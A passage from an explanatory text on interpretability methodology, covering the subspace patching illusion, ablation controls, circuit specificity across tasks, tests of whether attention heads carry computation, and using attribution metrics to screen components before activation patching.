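A mismatch in the test can also cause disagreement, so it is worth ruling out first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends matching the output and checking that the metrics use the same baseline and kind of perturbation, and that neither has a large approximation error. Layer metrics are often designed to measure different quantities, and a difference between necessity and sufficiency can be the most informative result of a cross-check.

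### The subspace patching illusion

Interventions can mislead too, particularly when a researcher moves from an agreed layer to a direction inside it. Patching along a direction replaces only part of an activation:

patched activation = b + ((a − b) · v) v

Here b is the activation on the current prompt, a is the activation on the other prompt, and v is a unit vector. If the patch changes the answer as intended, a natural conclusion is that the model stores the relevant information along v.

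Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that this can be wrong. Suppose that an MLP block's activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when Mary's name comes first in the sentence and −1 when John's does, but nothing later in the network reads it. Later components read the second number, which is 0 on both prompts. The block plays no part in the behaviour, but a patch along the diagonal between the two numbers makes it look important:

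| Intervention on the John-first prompt | Activation | What later components read |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Replace the whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Patch along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal combines a direction that carries the information but doesn't affect the output with a second direction that affects the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference between the prompts in the first direction to activate the second, which neither prompt would do on its own. If a researcher checked only whether the diagonal carried the information and whether patching it changed the output, both checks would pass, for unrelated reasons.

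Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. They trained a direction to carry the order of the names, once in the layer 8 MLP block and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed, where more than 100% means that it reversed the model's preference on average:

| Location | Trained direction | Direction without the part that later components can't read | Whole activation |
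|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, removing the unreadable part eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the original answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching directions at points like the residual stream, which all the information must pass through, and gathering evidence besides the change in output.

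Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They describe a network with three hidden numbers, x, 0 and x, whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal. But if a researcher removes the part of the third number's direction that can't affect the output, patching what remains has only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

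They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction reversed the model's preference on only 4.2% of prompts, and they interpret this low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure.

The objection is valid for the test that removes the unreadable part, but it doesn't apply to the comparison with the whole activation. Replacing all three hidden numbers in Wu and colleagues' network changes the output fully, whereas replacing the whole MLP activation in GPT-2 did not move the answer in the intended direction. The comparison therefore distinguishes the two cases, and it takes only one extra forward pass per prompt. It can still mislead, because replacing a whole component can have no effect if a backup component takes over.

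### Tests that should follow agreement

Agreement between A and B predicts that ablating layers 7 to 10 will damage the behaviour more than ablating other layers. A twelve-layer model has only 495 sets of four layers, so a researcher can ablate every set and see where this one ranks. The researcher can rank layers 6 and 11, which only one metric selected, among all 66 pairs in the same way. The prompts should be different from those used to produce the rankings, and the researcher should also ablate each layer alone and repeat all the ablations on an unrelated task.

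| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agreed layers matter on this task but not on the unrelated one | They do something specific to the behaviour |
| They matter equally on both tasks | The model needs them for almost everything |
| Each matters little alone, but all four matter together | They back one another up |
| Each matters alone, but removing them together does little | Their effects cancel |
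| The disputed pair matters as much as pairs of agreed layers | The shared set left out important layers |

Two layers can also cancel each other's effects. If one adds 2 to the logit difference and the other subtracts 2, removing either changes the output, but removing both doesn't. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore counts components as unimportant only if any combination of them can be removed without changing the output. By that standard both layers are important, although a test that only removes them together would not detect this.

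The unrelated task matters more than it might seem. Li and Subramani built circuits for six tasks in five models from the components that recurred across prompts, using two attribution metrics. One was a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients, and the other was the method from *RelP*. They then ablated each circuit on 200 held-out prompts from its own task and from the others. Specificity is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is:

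| Kind of component | Metric | Share of each prompt's components that recur | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Attribution patching | 89% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Attribution patching | 4% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt, and for most tasks they mattered more than random sets of the same size and type. But they mattered almost as much to other tasks. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

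The near-zero figure for attribution patching probably overstates the point. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so a circuit of 10% has about 23 components. In the Gemma 2 models, more than 90% of the circuit consisted of MLP blocks, and the 2B model has only 26. Ablating most of a model's MLP blocks would ruin its accuracy on nearly any task, so the ablation could not reveal a difference between circuits.

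To avoid this problem, Li and Subramani also ablated only the components exclusive to one task's circuit. This usually reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

They also found that the choice of metric affected the result more than the choice of task. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, circuits found by two metrics on the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits found by attribution patching on two different tasks had an average of 0.56. Much of the overlap between tasks came from blocks that attribution patching selects on any task, so a researcher who saw only the 0.56 could mistake it for evidence of a shared mechanism.

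For this reason, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends controls that match the selected components in layer, type and general importance. For whole layers, a researcher can match general importance by choosing control layers that cause similar damage on unrelated tasks when disrupted. If disrupting the layers the metrics agree on still causes more damage on the task under study, general importance doesn't explain the difference.

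Looking for a second circuit is also worthwhile. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the circuit it found for distinguishing living from non-living things, then repeats the search on what is left. It finds no strong backup, which supports the claim that the original circuit was necessary.

Ablation can establish that a layer matters, but an account of how it works has to predict what its activation carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four questions about an attention head:

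| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the behaviour need it? | Ablate the head |
| Is the information readable there? | Train a classifier on the head's activation |
| Does its own activation repair the damage? | Restore the activation after ablation, on the same prompt |
| Does it carry the computation? | Move the activation to a prompt that asks for something else |

Quirke's clearest example is arithmetic with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating five heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its original value. The largest drop on any other type of prompt was to 62%. A classifier could identify the type of task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head at the prompt's tokens undid 82% of the damage from ablating it.

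By the usual standards, this head is a good candidate for one that signals which operation to perform. If it does, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Doing so raised the probability of the addition answer by a factor of 3.4, but using an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by a factor of 3.8. The activation therefore did not carry the instruction to add. Without that control, the experiment would have seemed to show that it did.

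In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, but none of them passed the fourth. They came from three models, and the full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because if several heads carry the instruction, changing one leaves the others signaling subtraction. To check whether this kind of intervention can work at all, Quirke also added a known task direction to prompts that didn't specify the task. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same direction never overrode an explicit instruction. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, an override worked in one of three training runs, and the other two had no compact signal to move. The heads may therefore carry more than the test could detect.

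Follow-up tests can also disagree with one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three definitions of a faithful explanation, including one based on how much the output changes when a researcher removes the selected features and one based on how well the model does with only those features. It argues that the choice among them is not neutral. A researcher should therefore choose a test that fits the claim, and do so before seeing the results. Removing the layers suits a claim that they are necessary, and keeping only those layers suits a claim that they are sufficient.

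### Cross-checking as a cheap screen

Agreement is most useful for deciding what to test. Take 1,000 attention heads, of which 100 matter, and two metrics with the error rates from the start of this section and independent errors:

| Heads to test by intervention | Number of tests | Relevant heads found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 |
| Those that both metrics flag | 100 | 64 |
| Those that metric A flags | 260 | 80 |
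| Those that either metric flags | 420 | 96 |

Testing only the heads that both metrics flag finds 64% of the relevant heads with a tenth of the work of testing every head, while testing those that either metric flags finds nearly all of them with less than half the work. Shared errors do less harm here than when agreement itself is the evidence, because intervening on a head that both metrics wrongly flagged will show that it is irrelevant. But relevant heads that both metrics miss are never tested, so if the two metrics made identical errors, testing every flagged head would find only 80 relevant heads.

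*FlyHack* (2026) provides unusually complete evidence on how well a single metric can work as a screen, because it replaces each of the 604 connections in a model of the fly's visual system and measures the true effects. With every baseline tested, the attribution metrics ranked an important connection above an unimportant one more than 91% of the time. They were less accurate at the top of the ranking, where their top 20 included 9 to 13 of the 20 most important connections. A random 20 would include fewer than one on average, so the screen was very informative, but a researcher who wanted all 20 would have to test a much longer list.

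The metrics estimated the size of each effect less reliably. These estimates were meaningful only for the kind of replacement that the metric imitated, so it is safer to use such scores to choose candidates than to report effects.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), attribution narrowed the search to layers 21 to 35. Activation patching then identified the attention block in layer 24 as the most important component, both when corrupted and when restored. Corrupting it had a much larger effect than restoring it, which attribution alone had not established.

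There is weaker evidence that combining two criteria improves a screen. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) selects six heads by the size of their contribution, six by its direction and six by a score that combines both. Ablating the combined selection did at least as much damage as ablating either of the others. But the effects were small, and ablating the single-criterion selections lowered accuracy by 0.007 to 0.015 on a 0-to-1 measure.

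Nadaf also recommends using attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims. A researcher has little reason to screen twelve layers when they can ablate each one. Screening becomes useful when there are hundreds of heads, millions of neurons or large numbers of combinations.

A screen should also test some components that neither metric flagged, since otherwise it cannot show what it missed. In the example with 1,000 heads, testing only the agreed heads leaves 900 untested, of which 36 matter. A random sample of 50 from those 900 would contain about two of the 36.
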